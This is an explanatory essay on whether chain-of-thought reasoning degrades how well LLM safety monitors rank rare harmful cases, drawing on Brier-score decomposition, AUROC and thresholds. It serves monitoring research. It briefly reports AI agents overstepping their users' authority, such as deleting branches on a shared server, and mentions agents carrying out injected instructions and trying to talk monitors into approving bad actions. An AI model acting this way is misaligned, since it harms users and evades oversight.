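# Does chain-of-thought reasoning cost LLM monitors the fine-grained scores they need?

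## What a monitor's score is for

A large language model (LLM) monitor is a language model that checks another model. It reads the other model's inputs, outputs or actions and scores each one for how likely it is to be harmful, false or otherwise unwanted. Whoever runs the monitor picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. A flag may block a reply, stop an action or send the item to a human reviewer. Many recent monitors write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give the score. Whether that makes the score better or worse depends on what people use it for.

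The most familiar monitors are safety classifiers, which sort chat messages into safe and unsafe. Developers traditionally label thousands of examples under a safety policy and train a classifier on the labels, so the classifier has to infer the policy from the examples (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy itself as text and reason about how it applies to the message before giving a verdict.

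Hallucination detectors look for false statements. They are mostly used in systems that fetch documents and have a model answer questions from them. The detector takes the question, the documents and the answer, and judges whether the documents support the answer.

A third group of monitors watches AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. The AI company Anthropic describes one in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This monitor is built into Anthropic's programming tool and checks an agent's riskier commands before they run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. It should stop cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked an agent to clean up old branches of a code repository and the agent deleted branches on the shared server.

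"Chain-of-thought monitor" often means a monitor that reads another model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies this kind, and reports that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning did far better than one that had only the agent's actions and final outputs. The phrase can also mean a monitor that writes its own chain of thought before it scores, whatever it reads. The dispute over fine-grained scores concerns this second kind. A monitor can do both, but Anthropic's auto mode removes everything the agent wrote in its own defence, so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. The monitor then reasons at length about the commands that look suspicious.

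### Rare harm and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. How much a given false positive rate hurts depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are bad.

If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if it catches all 100 harmful conversations, only about one flag in a hundred is correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so at best about one flag in eleven is correct. The rate has to fall to about 0.01% before half the flags can be correct.

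A base rate this low is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates, from replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, that about 86 in every million turns would violate the company's harassment policy. Some targets are far rarer. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' runs for security incidents like those it had already found. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, under 2% of the total but still too many for people to read, so Anthropic had its model Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again.

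Accuracy, the share of all items that a monitor gets right, doesn't show any of this. In the example of a million conversations, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while one that catches every harmful conversation at a 1% false positive rate is only 99.0% accurate.

### A short queue

People have to review a monitor's flags, or at least the hard ones, and few reviewers are ever available. Anthropic runs monitors after the fact over its own staff's use of AI agents. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of one agent's run, to human reviewers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the blog rud.is. The monitors then covered only a sample of much of the traffic, as little as 0.2% of one large category. Anthropic has since extended them to most other internal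 use of agents, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If the number of reviewers stays the same, wider coverage means more candidates for each place in the review queue.

Long queues also wear people out. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts in a coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Those prompts were requests for permission rather than alerts from a monitor, but reviewers probably also become less careful after many false alarms.

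Suppose the service with a million conversations can review only 500 of them. It should review the 500 with the highest scores. The number of harmful conversations in that 500 then matters, but the order of the hundreds of thousands of plainly innocent ones doesn't. Now suppose the monitor gives exactly 0.99 to 80 harmful conversations and 4,920 harmless ones, and lower scores to everything else. No threshold can separate these 5,000, so the reviewers have to pick 500 of them at random, and on average they find 8 harmful conversations. Another monitor might flag the same 5,000 at a threshold of 0.5, and so have the same accuracy, but give them different scores that put 60 of the 80 harmful ones in the top 500. The reviewers would then find more than seven times as many harmful conversations with the same number of reviews.

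Scores near 0 and 1 can rank cases as well as scores in the middle. If three conversations move from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.990, 0.995 and 0.999, the operator can raise the threshold to match, and the queue stays the same. The ranking suffers when different cases get the same score, or when a harmless case scores above a harmful one. Extreme scores can come with either problem, or with neither. Scores also don't have to be correct probabilities to put cases in order. Whether 80% of the items scored at 0.8 are harmful is a separate property, which Murphy's decomposition, a tool from weather forecasting, measures separately from the ability to tell cases apart.

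### Getting a number out of a model

A monitor can give its score at once (direct scoring) or write a chain of thought first (reasoning-first scoring). Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the two on the same models in *Reasoning's Razor*. For direct scoring, they ended the prompt with the opening of an answer field, so the next token had to be the label, "Safe" or "Unsafe". For reasoning-first scoring, they added the same opening after the model finished its reasoning. In both cases, they took the score from the probabilities the model gave the two labels.

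A token-probability score is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each label. If the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.62 and "Safe" 0.36, with the remainder on other tokens, the score is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.36), or about 0.63. These scores can differ in the fourth decimal place, which is useful for ranking, but computing them requires access to the model's probabilities.

The operator can also ask the model how confident it is. If the model writes that a message is unsafe and that it is 85% sure, the score is 0.85. This is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. It works with any model that can write, but its scores are only as fine-grained as the numbers the model writes.

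The last method is to run the monitor several times with random sampling and count the verdicts. If seven of ten runs end in "unsafe", the agreement score is 0.7. Ten runs allow only eleven different scores and take about ten times as much compute as one. With reasoning-first scoring, each run may follow a different line of argument, so the spread of verdicts can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in any single run.

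### Thresholds in deployed systems

Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, are the clearest example of the usual practice. To limit false alarms, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how well the system held up against attackers. In a version that uses less compute, a small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a better one. It can flag this much because a flag leads only to a second check. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, these flag rates are approximate upper limits on the false positive rate.

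A threshold keeps its false positive rate only on traffic similar to the traffic used to set it. The earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish hard questions from dangerous ones.

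Auto mode in Claude Code works without a numerical threshold. Its first check gives a direct yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real commands from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless commands and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. When the monitor then reasoned about the flagged commands, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. A false alarm does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The system brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

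OpenAI also puts a fast classifier in front of a slower reasoning monitor. In the system for GPT-5.6, the classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and the reasoning monitor decides which category of threat, if any, a reply falls under and blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on deliberately difficult test cases, but gives no false positive rates alongside them. It also sets a risk threshold for whole accounts, and those that reach it may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person.

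Published figures for reasoning monitors often give little help to an operator with a review budget. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy and F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The larger model has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot. An operator cannot work out from these figures how much harm the model would catch if only one harmless message in a thousand could go to review.

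### What reasoning might do to the order

Chegini and colleagues studied this region, and their result is the main reason to worry. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model as a safety classifier and set the threshold to allow at most 1% false positives. The model caught 40.0% of the unsafe items when it scored them directly but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy in their experiments. They argue that reasoning drives the scores towards 0 and 1, so the model makes its mistakes with near certainty and no strict threshold can separate them from its correct verdicts. This seems plausible, because a chain of thought usually works towards one conclusion, and doubts that came up along the way may no longer affect the score by the time the model produces the label.

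Reasoning could just as plausibly put the cases in a better order. A case is often borderline only because a quick reading can't settle it, and a monitor that works through the chemistry or checks what the user authorized has information it would lack if it answered immediately. OpenAI found that reasoning models generally became better monitors when they reasoned for longer. It also says its policy-reading models are strong in nuanced areas that smaller classifiers handle badly, though it concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat them. In some recent launches, it has devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning.

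In auto mode, reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the monitor also missed more dangerous commands. Any monitor can make that trade by raising its threshold for flagging, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helped it rank dangerous commands above harmless ones. To test that, one would have to raise the direct check's threshold until it also blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands, then compare how many dangerous commands each version missed. This requires a score, because a yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust.

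## How to measure whether a score can rank cases

Weather forecasters faced this problem decades ago. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is wrong if it rains on only forty of them. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be right on average, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure that penalizes both faults, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into parts that measure each fault separately.

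### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a monitor has scored N cases. Write pᵢ for the score of case i, and yᵢ for the truth about it, which is 1 if the case is bad and 0 if it is harmless. The Brier score B is the average squared gap between the two:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect monitor gets 0, and one that gives every case 0.5 gets 0.25.

Murphy's decomposition assumes that the monitor uses a limited number of different scores, or levels. Write Pₖ for the score at level k and nₖ for the number of cases that receive it. The share of those cases that are bad is fₖ, and the base rate among all N cases is b. Then

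B = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σₖ (nₖ/N) (Pₖ − fₖ)²

RES = Σₖ (nₖ/N) (fₖ − b)²

UNC = b (1 − b)

REL is reliability, also called calibration error. Despite the name, a high value means that the scores are unreliable. It is zero when the share of bad cases at every level matches the score, so that exactly 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are bad. RES is resolution, which measures how much the share of bad cases differs between levels. It is zero when every level has the same share, because the score then carries no information about which cases are bad. UNC is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate, so the monitor can't change it.

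Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to understand reliability and resolution. We replace each of the monitor's scores with the observed frequency of bad cases at that score, so 0.99 becomes 0.63 if 63% of those cases were bad. Reliability is the amount by which this correction improves the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the corrected scores beat a forecast that gives every case the base rate. Resolution therefore depends only on which cases the monitor groups together, not on the score it gives each group.

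A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half have a 10% chance, but the model scores all of them 0.5. Half of all the cases are positive, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its resolution is 0, whereas scoring the two halves 0.9 and 0.1 would give a resolution of 0.16.

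The total Brier score is a poor guide when harm is rare, for much the same reason that accuracy is. In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful conversations in a million, a monitor that scores everything 0 has a Brier score of 0.0001. A second monitor that gives a score of 1 to all 100 harmful conversations and to 1% of the harmless ones has a Brier score of about 0.01, which is a hundred times worse. Nearly all of the second monitor's Brier score comes from the reliability term, because it gives a score of 1 to a group in which only about one conversation in a hundred is harmful. An operator would still much prefer the second monitor, because it flags every harmful conversation.

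### Sharpness and discrimination

The claim that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1 is a claim about sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no event means how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

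Gneiting and his co-authors argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, provided they are calibrated. When a monitor is calibrated, every score equals the frequency at its level, so the variance of the scores is exactly the resolution, and a monitor with more spread-out scores distinguishes cases better. This doesn't hold without calibration, because any monitor can write 0.99 instead of 0.7. Polarization, the movement of scores away from the middle of the scale towards 0 and 1, makes a monitor sharper whether or not it distinguishes cases any better.

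Discrimination is how well the scores separate bad cases from harmless ones, which is what an operator with a short review queue needs. Resolution comes close to measuring it but ignores direction. If a monitor's scores were reversed, so that the most dangerous group got the lowest score, the review queue would start with the least dangerous cases, but resolution would stay the same and only reliability would get worse.

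One way scores can become more extreme is through a strictly increasing rescaling, which changes the numbers but not their order. Sharpness and reliability change, but resolution and the review queue don't. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any rescaling that never reverses the order preserves the trade-off between recall and false positives, except where it creates ties. Recalibration usually uses this kind of rescaling, so it can repair reliability but can't restore an order that the score has lost.

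The second is merging, where cases that had different scores end up with the same one. Suppose several levels merge into a group g, and the share of bad cases in the whole group is f_g. The resolution lost is

Σ_g Σₖ (nₖ/N) (fₖ − f_g)²

where the inner sum runs over the levels k that went into group g. This is the variance of the event frequencies inside the merged groups, weighted by how many cases each group holds. If two levels had the same share of bad cases, merging them costs nothing, since the distinction between them was worthless. If one level was 50% bad and the other 90%, the loss is real, and no later processing of the merged score can undo it.

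### Three monitors

Suppose Monitor A sorts 1,000 cases, 139 of them bad, into four levels. From lowest to highest, the levels hold 700 cases (2% bad), 150 cases (20% bad), 100 cases (50% bad) and 50 cases (90% bad). The base rate is 0.139, so the uncertainty is 0.1197, and A's resolution is 0.0525.

If the operator flags only A's top level, the monitor catches 45 of the 139 bad cases, a recall of 32%, and flags 5 of the 861 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.6%. If the operator also flags the next level, recall rises to 68% and the false positive rate to 6.4%. With a limit of 1% on the false positive rate, the operator has to stop at the top level, where recall is 32%.

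Monitor B is monitor A with the top two levels merged and the bottom two merged. Its upper level has 150 cases, 95 of them bad, and its lower level has 850 cases, 44 of them bad. Resolution falls by only about 18%, to 0.0431, but recall at a 1% false positive limit falls to 0. The operator has to flag all 55 harmless cases in the upper level or none of them, so any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 6.4%. The operator could break the tie at random, reviewing cases from the upper level until about 1% of all harmless cases have come up. That would catch about 11% of the bad cases, a third of what A catches.

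Monitor C also has only two levels, but it sorts the cases better. It flags 130 cases, 125 of them bad, and misses 14 bad cases among the other 870. Its resolution is 0.101, nearly twice A's, and it catches 90% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 0.6%.

Now suppose B and C both output 0.99 for their upper level and 0.01 for their lower one, and A comes in two versions. One gives scores equal to the true frequencies, and the other stretches them to 0.001, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.999.

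| Monitor | Scores used | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution | Brier score | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calibrated | 0.02, 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0672 | 32% |
| A, stretched | 0.001, 0.01, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.0302 | 0.0525 | 0.0974 | 32% |
| B | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0206 | 0.0431 | 0.0971 | 0% |
| C | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1011 | 0.0187 | 90% |

B and C use the same two scores and are equally sharp, but at this limit one is useless and the other is excellent. The stretched version of A has no middling scores, yet it ranks cases exactly as well as the original. Polarization alone therefore doesn't show how well a monitor ranks cases. In the experiment by Chegini and colleagues, the evidence against reasoning is the drop in recall, which would be just as serious if the scores had stayed in the middle of the scale.

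Stretched A and B have almost the same Brier score, but B's is very slightly better, so anyone who chose by Brier score would pick B, the monitor that catches nothing. Stretched A's score suffers from bad calibration, which doesn't matter to an operator who only sets a threshold, while B's suffers from lost resolution.

Even resolution is an imperfect measure of how well a score ranks the top of the queue, because it doesn't account for where in the ranking distinctions are lost. B loses 0.0093 of resolution, 0.0053 from merging the top two levels and 0.0040 from merging the bottom two. Merging the top two reduces recall at 1% false positives to zero, while merging the bottom two doesn't affect it, because the operator was never going to review the bottom 850 cases.

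### What rounding cost human forecasters

People have long merged their own score levels, and the best data on how much accuracy this loses come from geopolitics. US intelligence reports often express uncertainty in words, such as "we assess" or "moderate confidence", on the theory that nobody can judge world politics more finely than that. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this theory on 888,328 numerical probability forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 questions in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into two, three or seven equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became.

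| Forecasters | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% worse | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters in each year of the tournament. Their percentages look very large partly because their Brier scores were so low to begin with, and partly because a few questions pull the average up. On the median question, rounding to two levels made their scores 142% worse, and rounding to seven levels made them 10% worse. Whether measured by the average or the median, rounding hurt the more knowledgeable groups of forecasters more.

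These losses reflect poor calibration as well as lost resolution, because the Brier score penalizes both and moving a forecast of 0.99 to 0.75 makes it badly calibrated. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast within each bin, which should remove much of the calibration damage, and they report that their findings held up. So a good part of the losses probably came from lost information.

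Rounding superforecasters' estimates into seven bins caused the largest losses at the ends of the scale, averaging 86% in the lowest and highest bins but only 1.8% for forecasts near even odds. For a skilled forecaster, the difference between 1% and 10% carries more information than the difference between 45% and 55%. This fits poorly with the idea that a useful score needs plenty of values in the middle. Across all forecasters, though, rounding the extreme forecasts very slightly improved the median score, presumably because many of those forecasts were overconfident.

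Friedman and colleagues estimated how many probability levels a person can use by finding the smallest number of bins at which rounding forecasts did no detectable harm. For the average superforecaster it was about eleven. The number depended far more on skill, practice and an hour of training in probability than on education or mathematical ability. The method probably understates the number, because it needs many forecasts to detect small losses. It also measures harm by the Brier score, and eleven levels might be plenty by that standard but still useless to an operator if the top level contains more than 1% of the harmless cases.

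### AUROC and the low end

The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses. AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half.

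AUROC ranks the monitors in the example sensibly, with C at 0.947, A at 0.897 in both versions, and B at 0.810. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing rescaling can change it. This makes it a much better test of the worry about reasoning than any measure of how extreme the scores are.

AUROC's weakness is that it averages over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and most of that range doesn't matter to anyone who runs a monitor. The part below 1% makes up only 1% of the area, so a monitor could fail completely there and still have an AUROC of 0.99. In the set of 1,000 cases, this would happen if the nine highest scores went to harmless cases and the monitor ranked everything else perfectly. Nine false alarms out of 861 harmless cases is more than 1%, so the monitor would catch no harmful cases within the 1% limit.

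AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, close to monitor A's. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of attacks and calculated that, if 2% of traffic were attacks, it would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, did better, and about 24% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 68% of attacks in the test data instead of the intended 80%.

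In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, a benchmark where tool results contain hidden instructions to the agent. But at a threshold Gao had fixed beforehand, meant to allow false alarms on 5% of the cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

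This result is a little less damning than it sounds. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt set one off, so the threshold had to allow far fewer than 5% false alarms per attempt. Also, with only 38 cases, a monitor that catches 7% of attacks would still miss all of them fairly often. But on two other datasets, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the bad cases at the same limit, while one with a lower AUROC of 0.935 caught 72%. You could not have predicted how useful these three monitors were from their AUROCs alone.

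One remedy is to measure only the relevant part of the curve. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines the partial AUC as the area between two chosen false positive rates. It gives an example with ten cases and two scoring functions, where the function with the higher full AUROC has the lower partial area between 10% and 20% false positives. Recall at 1% false positives is simpler because it is a single point on the curve, and it directly measures what the operator wants to know.

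### What ties do to these measures

When many cases share a score, two people can measure the same data and get different results. The clearest demonstration is from computer vision. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) had models that read images and text look for defects in photographs and unusual events in video. They took two scores from each answer. One used only the answer, such as "Yes" or "No", and the other used the probabilities that the model gave to all the possible answers. The model, the prompt and the probabilities were the same, so any difference between the two scores came from discarding the probabilities.

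The probabilities gave the better ranking in all 112 comparisons. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, recall at 1% false positives averaged 1.0% with the bare answers and 16.5% with the probabilities. On photographs of industrial parts, recall rose from 34.9% to 61.4%. To check whether ties caused the gap, Song and Lee kept the order given by the bare answers and used the probabilities only to order cases with the same answer. This recovered at least 95% of the average gap on every benchmark. Even among the inputs to which a model answered "No", the probabilities separated anomalies from normal inputs with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.89.

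Ties can also cause errors in calculating AUROC. Some programs process tied cases one at a time in file order, so the AUROC rises if the bad cases come first and falls if they come last. Song and Lee show that the gap between the best and worst order equals the share of bad-harmless pairs that are tied. For monitor B this share is 34%, so such a program could give any AUROC from 0.64 to 0.98. In Song and Lee's video data, the gap averaged 31 percentage points for the bare answers and 0.2 points for the probabilities. Giving half credit for each tied pair avoids the problem.

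Drawing straight lines between points on a curve can also mislead. A straight line from the origin to monitor B's only real operating point passes through 11% recall at 1% false positives. An operator can get that result on average by breaking ties at random, but no threshold produces it. Straight lines can be even more misleading on curves that plot precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall. In one case, Song and Lee found an area under the curve of 74% for bare answers, although no threshold gave a precision above 52%. The same interpolation distorts accuracy-rejection curves, which researchers use to judge stated confidence.

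More distinct scores don't guarantee a better ranking. When Song and Lee ran one model at higher numerical precision, the number of distinct scores on UCF-Crime rose from 137 to 65,885, but the AUROC only rose from 85.26 to 85.27. The extra digits separated cases that didn't need separating, or separated them more or less at random. Counting a monitor's distinct scores therefore doesn't show whether the differences between them are meaningful.

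### Bins and small samples

Murphy's formula works well for monitors A, B and C because each uses a few scores many times, but token-probability scores rarely repeat. If every case has its own score, the observed frequency at each score is either 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty. A monitor that produced random numbers with enough decimal places would also reach this maximum.

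The usual method is to sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and treat each bin as a level. For a polarized monitor, this hides the fine differences between scores that are in dispute. Stretched A gives scores of 0.001, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.999. With ten bins, the first two fall into the lowest bin and the last two into the highest, and the calculated resolution drops from 0.0525 to 0.0431, the same as B's, even though the ranking is intact. Equal-width bins could therefore make polarization look like lost resolution when comparing direct scoring with reasoning-first scoring.

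*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score when scores vary inside a bin. The full sum also adds the within-bin variance of the scores and subtracts twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes. The covariance is large when higher scores inside a bin go with more events, so it captures the fine ranking that the bins discard. In the researchers' example, 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperature, the three original terms overshot the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Resolution grew with the number of bins, although the forecasts were the same. The researchers suggest folding the two extra terms into resolution, which makes it depend much less on the choice of bins.

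Small samples cause errors even without bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives ten cases a score of 0.5. By chance, often four, six or seven of them will be bad instead of five, and the formula will count the difference as miscalibration. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term and underestimates uncertainty, while resolution can come out too high or too low. The paper offers a correction that reduces these biases and shows that no version of the decomposition can remove them completely.

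*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) introduced a more thorough fix, the CORP method, which uses the data to choose the bins. The method sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher share of bad cases than the next group up, it merges the two, repeating this until the share never falls as the score rises. Each case's corrected score is the share of bad cases in its final group. Reliability and discrimination are then calculated from differences in Brier scores, as in Siegert's version.

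CORP is useful for judging monitors because its discrimination term depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them doesn't change it. It also gives no credit to a monitor that ranks cases backwards, whereas Murphy's formula does. For monitors like A, B and C, where higher levels have more bad cases, the two methods give the same numbers. A worthless score can still get a little discrimination by chance under CORP, but far less than the perfect discrimination that Murphy's formula gives random numbers when every case is its own level.

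The preprint of the same work, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), applies CORP to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. With the old method, changing from nine bins to ten or eleven drastically altered one forecast's calibration plot. CORP doesn't require choosing the number of bins. In the same results, bad calibration hid the good ranking of the European weather centre's forecasts. Their Brier score of 0.266 was the worst of the four systems, and worse than giving the average chance of rain every day (0.244). But their discrimination term, 0.044, was the second best, so they did distinguish wet days from dry ones.

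Every decomposition still requires enough harmless cases. At a limit of 1% false positives, the recall figure for the invented monitors depends on the scores of eight or nine of the 861 harmless cases. Gao shows that at least 59 independent harmless cases are needed to set a threshold and be 95% sure that it respects a 5% limit. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest score that any harmless case received. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 harmless cases for this purpose, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit.

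The cases also have to be the units that the operator acts on. If a monitor checks each of ten steps in an agent's run, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of harmless runs.

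## Why token probabilities become extreme after reasoning

A reasoning-first monitor's token-probability score depends on the chain of thought it happened to write, so a second run on the same message may give a different score. Write x for the message, r for a chain and y for the verdict. The model's overall probability for a verdict is an average over every chain it could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

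P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can compute this sum in full, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length and a chain can run to hundreds of tokens. In practice, the monitor writes one chain and the operator reads P(y | x, r), the probability of the verdict given that chain. The paper argues that this probability overstates the model's confidence.

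### Uncertainty within and between chains

Suppose that 60% of the chains a monitor could write about a message end in "harmful", and that after each of these it gives "harmful" a probability of 0.99. After the other 40% it gives 0.01. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, so the message is borderline. An operator who runs the monitor once sees either 0.99 or 0.01, and can't tell from either number that another run could easily reverse the verdict.

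The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty here. Write pᵣ for the probability of "harmful" after chain r, and m for the average of pᵣ over all chains. Then

m(1 − m) = Σᵣ P(r | x) pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + Σᵣ P(r | x) (pᵣ − m)²

The left side is the total uncertainty about the verdict, which is largest when m is 0.5. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within chains, which remains after the monitor has written its reasoning. The second is the uncertainty between chains, which is how much the score varies from one chain to another. In the example, the total is 0.2404, with 0.0099 within chains and 0.2305 between them. A single score therefore can't show about 96% of the uncertainty. *ODAR* (2026) applies the same law to surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to its own output, and assumes that the between-chain part dominates in rigorous reasoning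 tasks.

Direct scoring gives a third number, the probability of the label without any chain of thought. It doesn't have to equal the average over chains. For example, a model might give "harmful" a probability of 0.7 when it scores a message directly, yet reach that label nearly every time it reasons first.

Uncertainty between chains can make a monitor rank messages badly when it runs only one chain per message. Suppose that 60% of chains end in "harmful" for every harmful message, 5% do for every harmless one, and the scores are again always 0.99 or 0.01. With one chain per message, the monitor gives 0.99 to 60% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. Its recall at 1% false positives is zero, because any threshold low enough to catch those harmful messages also flags at least 5% of the harmless ones. Averaging over many chains gives each harmful message about 0.598 and each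 harmless one about 0.059, which separates the two groups perfectly. If every chain about a given message led to the same verdict instead, a single score would equal the average, and averaging would not improve the ranking, however extreme the scores were.

Real scores also vary within the extremes, and those small differences could still be used to order the queue if they correlated with the correct labels. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

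### A test on vision-language models

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They ran Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B with and without an instruction to think step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version that its developers had trained to reason. The four datasets were Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming an animal's breed), OK-VQA (questions that require knowledge beyond the picture), MathVista (mathematics problems with figures) and MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam questions shown as images).

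Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. To calculate it, one throws out a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the error rate among the rest. If the confidence scores are informative, the error rate falls faster than it would if answers were thrown out at random. The ratio is the area between these two curves divided by what that area would be if every wrong answer were thrown out first. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, about 0 for a random one, and negative for one that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them towards 0 and 1 can't lower it.

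The table shows how the ratio changed for the 8B Qwen model when it reasoned. The token-probability score here is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ratio, token probability | Ratio, agreement score | Ratio, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 | 0.709 → 0.314 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 | 0.465 → 0.441 |
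| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 | 0.380 → 0.409 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 | 0.473 → 0.557 |

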